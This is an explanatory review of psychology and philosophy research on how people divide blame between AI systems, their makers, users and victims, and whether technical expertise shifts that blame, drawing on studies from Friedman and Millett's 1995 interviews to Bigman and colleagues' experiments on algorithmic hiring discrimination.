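# How technical expertise shapes whether people blame AI systems or their makers

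## What it means to blame a machine, and why expertise might matter

When an AI system or a robot harms someone, people can blame the machine, the people and companies that made it, the person using it, and sometimes the victim. Psychologists study how people divide the blame, philosophers argue about how they ought to, and courts decide who owes damages and how much. Technical expertise might matter because, according to a common belief, people who know how computers work see less of a mind in them and so blame the makers instead of the machine.

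Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave a case of this kind to American mock jurors, meaning study participants who decide a hypothetical legal case as a juror would. A woman posts videos of herself on TikTok. Someone uses a generative AI system to clone her voice from them and fake her kidnapping, and the scam works because a relative fails to verify the story. The scammer is the obvious culprit. But the AI system produced the voice, a company put that system into service, and the family left the recordings in public and didn't check. (The company that puts a system into service is its deployer, which may or may not also be its maker.)

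### Cause, blame and liability

Being causally responsible for a harm only means having contributed to it, while blame is a judgement that someone or something is at fault. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, illustrates the difference with a laboratory accident. A careful scientist gets a fly in her eye, stumbles and breaks a glass tube of toxin, and her colleagues die. She caused the deaths, but few people would blame her. If she belonged to a terrorist group and dropped the tube on purpose, she would cause the same deaths in much the same way, but she would be to blame for them.

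Legal liability means that the law requires someone to compensate for a harm or be penalised for it, and it can exist without blame. Kiener explains in *AI and Responsibility* that under strict liability, a person can owe compensation simply for having done a certain thing, whatever their state of mind. Blame can also exist without liability, and with AI it often does. An AI system is not a legal person in American tort law, the law of compensation for civil wrongs, so nobody can sue it and it cannot pay compensation.

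In *Moral judgment as information processing*, Guglielmo (2015) found that researchers use the everyday word "responsible" to mean causing an event, having a duty, or deserving blame. Participants who agree about blame may therefore give different answers when a questionnaire asks who is "responsible" for the voice scam. One may name the AI system because it made the voice, and another may name the company because it should have monitored the system.

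### How people arrive at blame

The most detailed account of how people get from a harm to a culprit is the Path Model of Blame, which Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, set out as a sequence of questions:

1. Did something happen that violates a norm?
2. Did an agent, a person or a group, cause it? If not, the observer may feel angry, sad or worried, but has nobody to blame.
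3. Did the agent bring it about intentionally?
4. If so, what were the agent's reasons? Good reasons (self-defence, say) reduce blame to a minimum, and bad ones raise it to the maximum.
5. If not, should the agent have prevented it, and could the agent have prevented it? Malle and colleagues call these obligation and capacity. Capacity covers both foreseeing the event and being physically able to stop it. Without both obligation and capacity there is no blame.

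People usually follow this order, but they skip questions whose answers they already know. In the voice scam, the scammer acted intentionally and for bad reasons. The company did not intend the scam, so its blame depends on whether it had a duty to guard against voice cloning and whether it could have foreseen the scam.

A machine may not meet an earlier condition for blame, which is to be what Malle and colleagues call a morally eligible agent. Such an agent must be subject to the norm and able to understand norms, remember them and adjust its behaviour to them. Moving about and reacting is not enough. Infants lack these abilities, so adults don't blame them. Whether people consider a chatbot eligible depends on what they think is going on inside it.

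Someone who swears at a frozen laptop may or may not be blaming it, since people also get angry at the weather. Unlike anger, blame needs grounds. It also differs from a judgement that an act is wrong. People accept "It's just wrong, I can't tell you why", but someone who says that a person deserves blame has to be able to say what for.

In 2014 the evidence for the Path Model was uneven. Many studies showed that intention and foreseeability matter, but few had varied obligation. Nguyen and colleagues have since found that the model's factors predict fairly well which of two parties mock jurors will fault more. Guglielmo, a co-author of the model, reviews a rival family of theories in which people first sense that an outcome or an agent is bad, and that feeling then influences what they believe about cause and intention. If this happens with machines, a person might think an AI system has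 a mind because they already blame it.

### How much mind a machine seems to have

In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) asked what people mean when they say something has a mind. They collected 2,399 online surveys in which people compared 13 characters two at a time, including a baby, a dog, a man in a vegetative state, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey covered either one mental capacity, such as feeling pain, or one personal judgement, such as which character the respondent liked more.

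The answers about 18 capacities fell along two dimensions, experience and agency. Experience covered 11 of them, including hunger, fear, pain and joy, while the other seven, including self-control, planning, memory and thought, came under agency. "Perceived experience" and "perceived agency" are more exact terms, since these are observers' ratings. God was rated high on agency and low on experience. *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI* reports that robots were rated as having moderate agency and little experience.

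The two dimensions, agency and experience, matter for blame because they correlated with different moral judgements. Respondents chose which of two characters would deserve more punishment if both had caused a person's death. Their answers correlated strongly with perceived agency (0.82) and weakly with perceived experience (0.22). Respondents also chose which character it would be more painful to harm, and those answers correlated strongly with experience (0.85) and weakly with agency (0.26).

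Researchers often cite that 0.82 as evidence that machines with more perceived agency will draw more blame. But it is a correlation across 13 characters, only one of which was a machine. It reflects differences between characters, such as people being more willing to punish an adult than a frog, and is little evidence about people who disagree about the same chatbot's mind. A later experiment, *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, found a less consistent relation. Participants played a game for money with a human, a robot or a computer, then judged whose decisions had led to a disappointing payout. Those who saw more agency in the robot after the game treated it less as the cause, while those who saw more experience in it gave it more responsibility. Neither relation appeared with the computer.

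People do blame machines. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) reviews experiments in which roughly 60 to 70 per cent of participants were comfortable blaming an artificial agent for violating a moral norm. In several of these studies, participants blamed an agent more when they perceived it as having more of a mind.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that anyone deserves the blame when a learning machine does harm. The argument goes back to 2004, when Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, imagined an adaptive elevator that strands an executive on the 34th floor, making him miss an expensive meeting. Matthias argued that responsibility requires control, which the manufacturer no longer had because the elevator had changed its own parameters to suit the building's traffic and nobody could have predicted what it would do that day. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow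 (2007) considered an autonomous weapon that bombs surrendering soldiers. He argued that it would be unjust to hold the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine responsible, and that the case against the people behind a machine weakens as it becomes more autonomous. Kiener replies that there is no gap. He argues that anyone who causes a harm they had a duty to guard against must answer for it, even if they did nothing wrong, as a careful lorry driver must after running over a child through bad luck. When an automated lorry kills someone, this could apply to many people, including software engineers, testers and users. But answering for a harm, in Kiener's sense, means explaining oneself and perhaps apologising, which a person can do without being to blame. Much of Matthias's worry therefore survives, because there could be many people who must answer for a harm and still nobody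 at fault.

### The claim about expertise, and its rivals

The common belief about expertise is really two claims, linked in a chain:

- Expertise lowers perceived mind.
- Lower perceived mind moves blame from the machine to its maker.

Expertise might reduce perceived mind because someone who understands how software turns recordings into a synthetic voice has less need of words like "wanted" or "decided" to explain the result. This can't always hold, since some computer science students in a 1995 study blamed the computer. Stuart and Kneer also cite an experiment by Shank and DeSanti in which participants saw more mind in an AI system, and blamed it more, when they were given information about its algorithm. That fits the idea that mind and blame go together, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that knowing more about a system makes it look less like a mind.

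The link between perceived mind and the maker's blame resembles a philosophical argument by Sparrow, who holds that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. If the machine is not autonomous, the people behind it can be responsible. Stuart and Kneer worry about the opposite shift, in which people blame robots and therefore excuse their designers, owners and users.

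Ordinary people may not reason like this, and the Path Model gives no reason to expect it. In that model, a company's blame depends on its own obligation and capacity to prevent the harm. Deciding that the AI system has no mind rules out blaming the system, but it need not change how much people blame the company. They might blame the scammer or the victim instead. Some of the blame might also disappear, because the model doesn't require the total to stay constant.

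Expertise could also change how people judge makers without changing how much mind they perceive in the machine. Matthias points out that a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors to learn, whereas the traditional assumption is that every error is the programmer's. An expert who has watched such systems misbehave may therefore see the harm as something nobody could have foreseen. Under the Path Model, this would mean the maker lacked the capacity to prevent the harm, so the expert would blame the maker less than a layperson would.

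But an expert also knows what a careful team could have done. Malle and colleagues cite an experiment in which people blamed a driver more for a freak accident after researchers drew their attention to seat belts as a precaution. Knowing about a software test that a team didn't run could similarly lead an expert to blame the team more. Engineers could disagree about who was to blame for the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists software errors, inadequate testing, bad interface design and poor follow-up of accident reports among the causes. An engineer could read this as a list of things the manufacturer should have done, or as evidence that the accident needed many failures at once and that no single person was to blame.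 The second reading is close to what the investigators Leveson and Turner concluded.

Experts may also blame makers less because they identify with them. Stuart and Kneer report a study by Hong in which people blamed automated drivers more than human drivers for the same accidents. The suggested explanation was that participants identified with the human drivers and forgave them a little. A programmer reading about another programmer's mistake is in a similar position. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped* also notes that blaming can harm the critic, and faulting one's own profession probably does more harm than faulting somebody else's.

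### Two ways to measure blame

Studies of these questions measure blame in two formats, and the choice of format can reverse the result. In a fixed-sum allocation, the shares must total 100 per cent, so more for one party means less for the others. Nguyen and colleagues used this format in a case about a leaked manuscript, where three of their mock jurors each gave 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI system. With separate ratings, participants rate each party on its own scale. Stuart and Kneer had participants read about "Jarvis", who uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater, and rate how much blame Jarvis deserves from 1 to 7. Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot, depending on the version.

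Suppose that laypeople and experts rate three parties separately from 0 to 100, and that both groups would assign shares in exact proportion to those ratings. The numbers here are invented.

| Party | Laypeople, rating | Experts, rating | Laypeople, share | Experts, share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 80 | 10 | 40% | 10% |
| Company | 80 | 60 | 40% | 60% |
| User | 40 | 30 | 20% | 30% |
| Total | 200 | 100 | 100% | 100% |

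The experts blame the company less than the laypeople do on the separate ratings (60 against 80), but give it a larger share of the blame on the fixed-sum allocation (60 per cent against 40). Both results reflect the same opinions. The experts blame everybody less, but they blame the machine much less, so the company's share of their total blame is larger.

This is a serious problem for the claim that people shift blame to makers when they see less of a mind in the machine. If people in a fixed-sum study assign less blame to the machine, they have to assign more to someone else, and some of it will usually go to the maker. Only separate ratings can show whether anyone thinks worse of the maker than before. Fixed-sum answers are still useful because courts that reduce a victim's compensation by the victim's share of fault need percentages.

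### Three ways to study expertise

Some researchers study the role of expertise by comparing experts with laypeople, grouped by occupation or training. But software engineers differ from the public in much besides their knowledge of software, including age, income and whose side they are likely to take. Other researchers measure AI literacy, a person's understanding of AI on a scale that covers non-specialists, and test whether it is correlated with blame. This method includes the many people who are neither novices nor engineers, but high scorers may still differ from the rest in other ways, and a self-reported score may partly measure confidence.

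In the remaining design, researchers randomly choose which participants receive an explanation of the system. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, so a difference in blame beyond what chance would produce must come from the explanation. Only this design shows cause, but the cause it tests is a few paragraphs of information, which may be a poor substitute for years of training. Researchers also can't randomly assign beliefs about the machine's mind. If the explanation lowers both perceived mind and blame for the machine, the drop in perceived mind may have caused the drop in blame, or the drop in blame may have come first, as the theories that put blame first would predict.

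## Computer science students who blamed the computer, 1995

If knowing how computers work keeps people from blaming them, computer science students should be among the least likely to do it. For *It's the Computer's Fault*, Friedman and Millett (1995) interviewed 29 of them at a leading research university in California, for an hour and a half each. They wanted to find out whether people who "blame the computer" mean it or are only using a figure of speech. All 29 students were men, because too few women were taking the subject for Friedman and Millett to interview equal numbers as planned.

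The students judged two hypothetical cases. In one, a computer that administers radiation treatment mistakenly gives a cancer patient too much radiation, as the Therac-25 did in real life. In the other, a computer that assesses job seekers mistakenly rejects a qualified worker. Friedman and Millett wrote three versions of each case, varying the human role. In the first, the system ran entirely by itself. In the second, someone with little authority or expertise, such as a hospital orderly, operated it. In the third, someone with plenty of both, such as the attending physician, oversaw it.

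On average, 21 per cent of the students (six people) consistently blamed the computer. Neither the case they were judging nor the human's role in it made a significant difference. It is a little surprising that the human's role didn't matter more, since a physician who oversees the machine is an obvious person to blame instead. But with so few students blaming the computer in any version, only a very large change would have been statistically significant.

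### Whether a computer decides anything

Friedman and Millett also asked whether computers can make decisions and whether they can have intentions. Seventy-nine per cent of the students said that computers make decisions, and 45 per cent said that computers have intentions. Eighty-three per cent said at least one of these, and 41 per cent said both.

These figures are high, given the common belief that technical training makes people see less mind in machines. The students knew that a program follows rules, and 95 per cent of them cited something of the kind when explaining their answer about decisions. But they drew opposite conclusions from it, and most thought that computers decide. One said of the computer's choice that "it's a decision but not an open-ended one". Another denied that the computer decides anything, because "somebody has already told it how to proceed". This second student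 reasoned as experts are supposed to, looking past the machine to whoever programmed it.

But every student who believed that computers make decisions said that these differ from human decisions. Of the 13 who believed that computers have intentions, 10 said that these differ from human intentions, and none of the 13 gave more than a vague reason for the belief. The students who denied that computers have intentions gave somewhat better reasons. Many pointed to rule-following or to a lack of emotions, consciousness or a soul, although about a third gave no developed reason either. So the 45 per cent may include students who were applying a familiar word loosely to a machine.

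Students who saw some agency in computers did not necessarily blame them. By the figures above, at least 18 of the 29 thought that computers decide or have intentions but did not consistently blame the computer for the harm.

### Blaming a computer and blaming a person

Students gave very different reasons for blaming computers and blaming people. When they blamed the computer, 96 per cent of their justifications referred to its part in the events that led to the harm. When they blamed people (the system's designer, its operator or the organisation's administrators), 80 per cent of their justifications referred to a failure to meet a reasonable standard, for example through negligence.

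Having a part in the sequence of events is causal responsibility, which the careful scientist with a fly in her eye also has. In the Path Model, causal responsibility only gets an observer as far as the second question. The six students may therefore have meant that the computer did it, but not that it was at fault.

This reading doesn't explain why about four-fifths of the 29 students did not blame the computer. Both cases attributed the harm to a computer error, so all the students knew that the computer had helped to cause it. If blaming the computer meant no more than that, nearly all of them should have blamed it. Perhaps the six who did used the word "blame" more loosely than the rest. Or perhaps they did think the computer was at fault but, when asked why, could only point to what it had done. Loose usage seems more likely, because students readily talked about negligence when they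 blamed people. But the evidence is thin. The 96 per cent comes from about six students, who each judged several versions of the cases. Sorting the justifications into types was also partly subjective. A second scorer agreed with the first on 74 per cent of them, compared with 96 per cent on the simpler question of whether a student had assigned blame.

The students' reasons for withholding blame differed just as much. When they declined to blame the computer, 97 per cent of their justifications cited some quality of computers that diminishes their agency, a reason no student gave for a person. When they declined to blame a person, it was usually because the person had performed adequately (55 per cent of justifications) or had deferred to an authority (41 per cent), as an orderly might. In Malle and colleagues' terms, the students were asking whether the computer was a morally eligible agent,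 whereas they assumed that people were and considered what the person had done.

This fits half of the claim that when people see less of a mind in a machine, they blame it less and its maker more. Students who thought a computer lacked the right sort of agency didn't blame it. Friedman and Millett did not publish how many students blamed the designer, so it is unknown whether these students blamed the maker more as a result.

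These interviews also cannot show whether 21 per cent is low compared with laypeople, because Friedman and Millett did not interview any. In the experiments that Stuart and Kneer review, a much higher 60 to 70 per cent of participants were comfortable blaming an artificial agent, though they were reading about different machines, many years later, and answering different questions. The 21 per cent is also imprecise because it represents only six of 29 students. Even if the 29 had been a random sample of such students, the true share could be anywhere between about 10 and 38 per cent. The interviewers also asked how much blame the computer deserved, but only asked students who had blamed it, so they had at most six answers to analyse.

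Friedman and Millett nevertheless concluded that designers should make the system itself show users that a person, not the computer, is responsible for the results. Some other researchers at the time wanted designers to exploit people's tendency to treat computers socially. Friedman and Millett didn't test their proposal. If the six students were only naming a cause, they may not have needed such a reminder, although other users might.

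### Politeness to computers

The communication researcher Clifford Nass and his team ran a long series of experiments on the social tendency that worried Friedman and Millett. In *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia* (1993), for instance, people who knew computers well judged a computer's praise of another computer more valid than its praise of itself, as they would with a person.

The best-known experiment, from 1994, was about politeness toward computers. Students at Stanford studied a set of facts on a desktop computer and took a test. The computer then displayed their results and praised its own performance as a tutor. Students who evaluated the tutoring on the same computer gave it an average of 5.6, while those who used an identical computer in another room gave it 4.5. The first group was apparently being polite to the computer. The students used computers daily, and many of them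 wrote programs.

Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, argued that people apply social rules to computers mindlessly. They proposed that a few humanlike cues, such as words on a screen or a role normally filled by a person, trigger habits people have learned with other people, regardless of what they believe about computers. Participants in these experiments denied that they would ever behave this way. If Nass and Moon are right, a long interview like Friedman and Millett's records what computer science students think on reflection and may miss how they react when a machine fails them.

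Experience might even strengthen these reactions. When Daniel Johnson and colleagues informally surveyed computer users, most expected experienced users to be less likely to treat computers as people. But in their 2004 experiment, experienced users responded to a computer's flattery much as people respond to flattery from a person, and inexperienced users did not. Johnson and Gardner (2007), in *The Media Equation and team formation*, found a similar pattern among 60 Australian students. Experienced users who worked in a team that included a computer rated its information lower than other experienced users did, while inexperienced users showed no such reaction. Johnson and Gardner interpret this as the harshness people show towards a disappointing member of their own group. They suggest that practice makes using a computer automatic, and that people acting automatically are more likely to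 respond to misleading cues, but they acknowledge that there is very little evidence for this. Experience with computers is also not the same as technical expertise, since someone can use a word processor for twenty years without learning how it works.

The politeness result did not replicate when Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the 1994 procedure with 132 participants, up from 20 in the original comparison. Their average evaluation was 5.7 whichever computer they used to give it. Heyselaar's explanation is that people respond socially to technology while it is new to them, and desktop computers no longer are. She also considers the possibility that participants assumed the two computers were connected and were polite to both. Gambino, Fox and Ratan, in *Building a Stronger CASA*, argue that the theory needs expanding because people,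 technologies and the ways people use them have all changed. The early findings about experienced users may therefore not apply to people who now work with AI every day.

### Scapegoats and unseen programmers

Moon and Nass (1998), in *Are Computers Scapegoats*, studied when users blame a computer for a failure and when they credit it with a success. People tend to take the credit when things go well and blame someone else when they don't, a habit psychologists call self-serving bias. Moon and Nass expected the bias to weaken when a computer's "personality" resembled the user's, and in an experiment with 80 people it did. Participants with a similar computer blamed it less and themselves more after a bad outcome, and gave it more credit after a good one, than participants with a dissimilar computer did. Participants who had more control over the outcome also attributed it more to themselves,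 whether it was good or bad.

A feeling of likeness to the computer was enough to change whom participants blamed, so differences in blame need not come from different views about how computers work. People may also blame makers less when they identify with them, as Hong's driving study hinted. But the participants were explaining their own results in a laboratory task, and people may be less willing to excuse a computer that has injured a stranger.

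Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, tested whether people using a computer are really responding to its programmer. They gave all participants the same interaction, but told some that they were dealing with a computer and others that they were dealing with the software's programmers. The two groups responded differently, so those who thought they were dealing with a computer weren't simply treating it as a stand-in for the programmer. Johnson and Gardner add that most participants in such experiments say they had no programmer in mind. Sundar and Nass did not measure blame, but if users rarely think of the maker while they work, they may not think to blame the maker unless something reminds them. That makes Friedman and Millett's advice more attractive.

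### Tool or social actor

Other researchers tried to explain why some people hold computers responsible and others do not. George Marakas, Richard Johnson and Jonathan Palmer set out a theory in *A theoretical model of differential social attributions toward computing technology* (2000), and Johnson and colleagues spent the next 15 years testing it in the laboratory.

The theory places people's general beliefs about computers on a scale, from seeing the computer as a tool they control to seeing it as an independent social actor that can influence them. *Influence of Individual Psychological Traits on Attribution Toward Computing Technology* (Falaleeva and Johnson, 2002) describes a 13-item questionnaire for placing people on this scale. Another 17 items cover how a person interprets one particular session with a computer. People who attribute their performance and feelings in that session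 to something about themselves are treating the computer as a tool, while those who attribute them to something in the computer are treating it as a social actor. These attributions are closer to causal responsibility than to blame, since nobody has to be at fault and no third party has to come to harm.

The researchers expected four traits to matter:

- self-esteem
- neuroticism, a proneness to anxiety
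- locus of control, which is how far people think that they control what happens to them
- computer self-efficacy, people's belief in their own ability with computers.

The researchers predicted that secure and confident people would see a computer as a tool, while anxious people and people who felt they had little control over events would see it as a social actor. To make a computer seem more social, they used a holiday-planning program in which an animated character with a synthetic voice helped the user choose.

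In a laboratory study of 240 students and professionals, Johnson, Marakas and Palmer (2006), in *Differential social attributions toward computing technology*, found that the traits (combined into one measure), people's general beliefs about the social role of computers, and the interface all influenced how people attributed responsibility. Some people attributed independent agency to the computer, and a distinctly social interface made this more likely. The influence of the traits is less certain than the rest, because an earlier test had found no direct link between them and the attributions, only an indirect one through people's general beliefs. Johnson, Veltri and Thatcher (2015), in *Beliefs and Attributions toward Computing Technology*, later found with 152 participants that social cues in the interface changed how traits and beliefs were related to attributions, and recommended looking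 at each trait separately.

The effect of the interface has the best support because it was tested in a randomized experiment. In *Attributions of responsibility toward computing technology*, Johnson, Veltri and Hornik (2008) randomly gave 391 participants either a traditional interface or one with more social cues. Those with the more social interface attributed more responsibility to the computer. Women also attributed more responsibility to it than men did, whichever interface they had. This makes the absence of women from Friedman and Millett's interviews a more serious limitation, because a mixed group of computer science students might have blamed the computer more often.

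Computing skill is not among the three predictors that this research has consistently identified, though it may still have an effect. The closest measure in Falaleeva and Johnson's plan was computer self-efficacy, which is confidence rather than skill. In the main study, self-efficacy was only one part of a combined measure, so even the effect of confidence is hard to separate from that of self-esteem or anxiety.

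Experience did matter in a later study of ordinary computer failures, *The role of attributional judgments when adopted computing technology fails* (Vishwanath and LaVail, 2013). Vishwanath and LaVail asked Microsoft Windows users about other people's PC problems. Experienced users and early adopters were far more likely to blame the other users, while later adopters were far more likely to blame the technology. More experienced people therefore blamed the machine less, as the common belief predicts, but they blamed the user, not the maker. Vishwanath and LaVail explain this partly by self-esteem, because people who have committed to a technology want to believe that they chose well. An engineer who has helped to build a system presumably has even more reason to think well of it.

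## Technology workers judging a discriminatory hiring algorithm

Amazon once developed a hiring algorithm that marked down CVs containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". The company scrapped it and said it had never used it. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight experiments based on the case, with over 3,900 participants in the US, Canada and Norway. The Norwegians worked in technology, so their answers give some idea of whether people who know more about AI judge a harmful algorithm differently.

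In most of the experiments, participants read about a software company called AeonTech that hires almost no women. The cause is the first stage of hiring, when every application gets one to five stars. Some participants read that a human resources (HR) specialist gave women fewer stars, and others read that a self-learning algorithm did.

### Less outrage at an algorithm than at a person

In the main test, 770 Americans rated how angry, outraged and disgusted they were at the discrimination. Their ratings averaged 61 out of 100 for the algorithm and 73 for the specialist, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations. Bigman and colleagues call this the algorithmic outrage deficit. Outrage is an emotion, which is not quite the same as a judgement about who is at fault.

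The difference was not significant among the first 240 people, so the researchers recruited more, which makes a false positive more likely. But five further experiments, covering race and age as well as gender, also found deficits of 0.26 to 0.80 standard deviations. The smallest deficit came from the largest sample, 1,503 people who roughly represented the British population, and is probably the best guide to how the public would react.

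In six experiments, Xu, Yu and Peng (2022, *Algorithmic discrimination causes less desire for moral punishment than human discrimination*) also found that people had less desire to punish discrimination by an algorithm than by a human. The gap was 0.27 standard deviations in the first experiment, just short of statistical significance, and 0.38 in the second. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026, *Moral deficiency in AI decision-making*) found larger gaps, of roughly 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, when they measured people's thoughts, feelings and intended actions together.

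Bigman and colleagues argue that people are less outraged by a discriminatory algorithm than by a human specialist because they think the algorithm is less motivated by prejudice. They asked participants whether the algorithm or the specialist was sexist, disliked women and so on. In the first experiment, the algorithm averaged 54 out of 100 on these questions and the specialist 72. In the main test, this difference in perceived prejudice statistically accounted for all of the difference in outrage, but the outrage may have come before the perception of prejudice. Participants also did not see the algorithm as neutral, since they gave it a score as high as 54.

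Participants also had no clear idea of why an algorithm would discriminate. In a short additional survey of 183 people, respondents agreed about equally that such an algorithm copies earlier decisions, that it reflects its programmers' views, and that it makes its own decisions. One might expect people who work with software to have firmer views.

### What the technology workers thought

Bigman and colleagues recruited the technology workers through HR managers at five Norwegian companies that provide technology for banking and finance. They asked the workers to imagine that their own company had put either "Mr. Davie", an HR specialist, or an AI program called COMPNET in charge of hiring programmers and engineers, and that the specialist or program had penalised every CV containing the word "women's". Of the 206 employees who finished the survey, 155 correctly remembered whether a person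 or a program had made the decisions.

As a group, the technology workers were less outraged by the program (6.16 out of 7) than by Mr. Davie (6.60), a gap of 0.34 standard deviations. The gap was similar (0.28) among online participants in the US and Canada who read nearly the same story. The workers were more outraged than the online participants in both versions, but this may have nothing to do with their occupation, because they were also imagining their own employer and lived in a different country.

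The researchers measured AI knowledge with a single question, which asked the workers to rate from 1 to 7 how much they knew about AI compared with the average Norwegian. The more they said they knew, the larger the deficit was. Workers one standard deviation below the group's average were about equally outraged by the program and by Mr. Davie. The deficit was about 0.4 points for workers at the average and about 0.9 points for those one standard deviation above it.

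In the published analysis, people who knew more about AI reacted less strongly to discrimination by an algorithm, as the common belief about expertise would predict. The relationship was statistically significant (p = 0.015). The American Psychological Association's press release, *People less outraged by gender discrimination caused by algorithms* (2022), nevertheless reported that AI knowledge "didn't appear to make a difference". This is right only in the sense that knowledge did not eliminate the gap in outrage between algorithmic and human discrimination.

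This result is shaky, though. The published figures imply that the gap grew by about half a point with each extra point of self-rated knowledge (95 per cent confidence interval about 0.1 to 0.9). Neither part of the pattern was significant alone. More knowledgeable workers were somewhat less outraged by the program (p = 0.054) and, if anything, more outraged by Mr. Davie (p = 0.18), whose average outrage rating was already so close to 7 that it had little room to rise. Bigman and colleagues had not registered the study in advance, and they called this analysis exploratory in an earlier draft of the paper. They also measured knowledge with a single self-rating, which may partly reflect confidence.

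Even if the relationship is real, the reason for it is unknown, because the researchers didn't ask the technology workers how prejudiced they thought COMPNET was. Knowledgeable workers may have seen less of a mind in it. They may also have thought that a program is easier to correct than a person, or sympathised with the people who built it. Only the first explanation would support the claim that expertise makes people see less of a mind in AI.

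The workers also said how far they thought that the culprit should be replaced, and whether the company should apologise publicly, conduct an internal audit and try to hire more women. None of these answers differed significantly between Mr. Davie and the program. With 155 people, the study could easily have missed a modest difference, but it gave no sign that the workers expected more of the company when the culprit was a program.

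### Knowing about the firm

In another experiment, facts about the people who made an algorithm changed how outraged participants were. Bigman and colleagues asked 783 people in the US and Canada to imagine that an algorithm called COMPNET or a man called Mr. Davie had discriminated against women at Amazon. Some of those who read about COMPNET also learned about its maker, a supplier called Beyond Computers. In one version, men had founded and managed the supplier, 95 per cent of its programmers were men, it paid men more, and it was known as a hostile place for women to work. In another, women had founded and managed it, half its programmers were women, and it paid men and women equally.

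| Who discriminated | Perceived prejudice (1–7) | Outrage (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Mr. Davie | 5.10 | 5.85 |
| COMPNET, from the sexist supplier | 5.05 | 5.83 |
| COMPNET, supplier not mentioned | 4.20 | 5.52 |
| COMPNET, from the egalitarian supplier | 3.79 | 4.96 |

The supplier's sexist record eliminated the deficit. Participants reacted to its algorithm almost exactly as they did to Mr. Davie, although the algorithm had done the same thing in every version. Some may have reasoned that sexist programmers write sexist software, much as one of Friedman and Millett's students focused on whoever had told the computer how to proceed. But Bigman and colleagues acknowledge that reading about an unpleasant company may simply have made people feel worse about everything connected with it. The experiment also didn't measure how much participants blamed the supplier, because the questions were about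 COMPNET's behaviour.

In *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) showed 716 people a hiring algorithm biased against Black applicants. Telling some of them that algorithms learn from past human decisions, and so repeat human biases, had little or no effect on how fair or trustworthy they found it. Information about the history of unfair hiring made White participants more negative about the algorithm and participants from racial minorities more positive. Lima and colleagues suggest that reminding people of past human bias can make an algorithm look more objective by comparison.

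These participants judged fairness and trust, not blame, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable. But the experiments suggest that "knowing more" is too vague. One programmer may have heard that a supplier treats women badly, while another may understand how the supplier's model learned from old CVs. Both know more than the public, but they may react to the same algorithm in opposite ways.

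### How much blame the company escapes

Bigman and colleagues also concluded that people are less likely to hold an organisation responsible when its algorithm discriminates. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about outrage at the discrimination itself.

In one experiment, 458 Americans rated their outrage at AeonTech before and after they learned about the discrimination. Outrage was higher from the start when an algorithm screened applicants (24 out of 100) than when a specialist did (11). Learning about the discrimination raised outrage by 41 points when an algorithm was responsible and by 49 when a specialist was. The smaller rise for the algorithm fits the theory, but final outrage was still slightly higher for the algorithm (65) than for the specialist (60), though the difference was not significant.

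In another experiment, 211 people compared two companies side by side and answered questions about blame, punishment and anger for each. The combined answers averaged 54 for the company with the algorithm and 60 for the company with the specialist. The difference was significant but small, and seeing both companies together may have exaggerated it. In the same experiment, a company also got less praise when an algorithm, rather than a person, had improved its gender balance (42 against 51).

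Among judgments of the company, the largest effect was on legal liability. The 225 participants, all men, read that women were suing AeonTech for intentional discrimination under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which required proof of intentional prejudice. They rated the company's liability at 49 out of 100 if an algorithm had discriminated and 67 if a specialist had, a difference of 0.61 standard deviations. The difference might be smaller for a jury of men and women, because in the British sample men were clearly less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, but this gap was smaller and only marginally significant among women.

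The question itself partly explains this difference. A company has a better defence if the lawsuit depends on intent and people doubt that an algorithm intends anything. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) notes that most real discrimination by algorithms would not count as intentional discrimination in the US, but that EU law on direct discrimination could cover many cases because it looks at the grounds for a decision. The Path Model also allows for blame without intent, but Bigman and colleagues did not ask whether AeonTech should have tested its algorithm.

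The most direct challenge comes from a preregistered Dutch experiment with 2,483 people. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) found that the public held government bodies no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by a person. People may expect more of a public body than of a software company, or may have understood "responsible" to cover the body's duties as well as its faults. They did assign more responsibility to a body that had developed its algorithm in-house than to one that had outsourced the work. Outsourcing an algorithm's development may therefore protect an organisation's reputation more than using an algorithm instead of a person does.

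### Is this evidence against the claim?

In Bigman and colleagues' experiments, people saw less prejudice in the algorithm than in the human specialist, but they judged the company about as harshly, or more leniently, when the algorithm discriminated. Most of these experiments compared a machine with a human, so the results don't necessarily contradict the claim that people blame a machine's maker more when they see less mind in the machine. That claim is about differences between machines, or between people's views of one machine.

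Replacing a person with an algorithm changes the motives in the story as well as the amount of mind. The HR specialist is an employee, so his sexism reflects badly on the company that hired him and let him carry on. If an algorithm takes his place, there may be nobody left in the story with a bad motive. The company then looks better for a reason unrelated to whether one algorithm seems more humanlike than another. Hu and colleagues' results have the same limitation. Stronger moral responses went with more perceived experience (a correlation of 0.47), but perceived experience was so closely tied to whether the decision-maker was human (0.80) that the first correlation provides little evidence about differences between machines.

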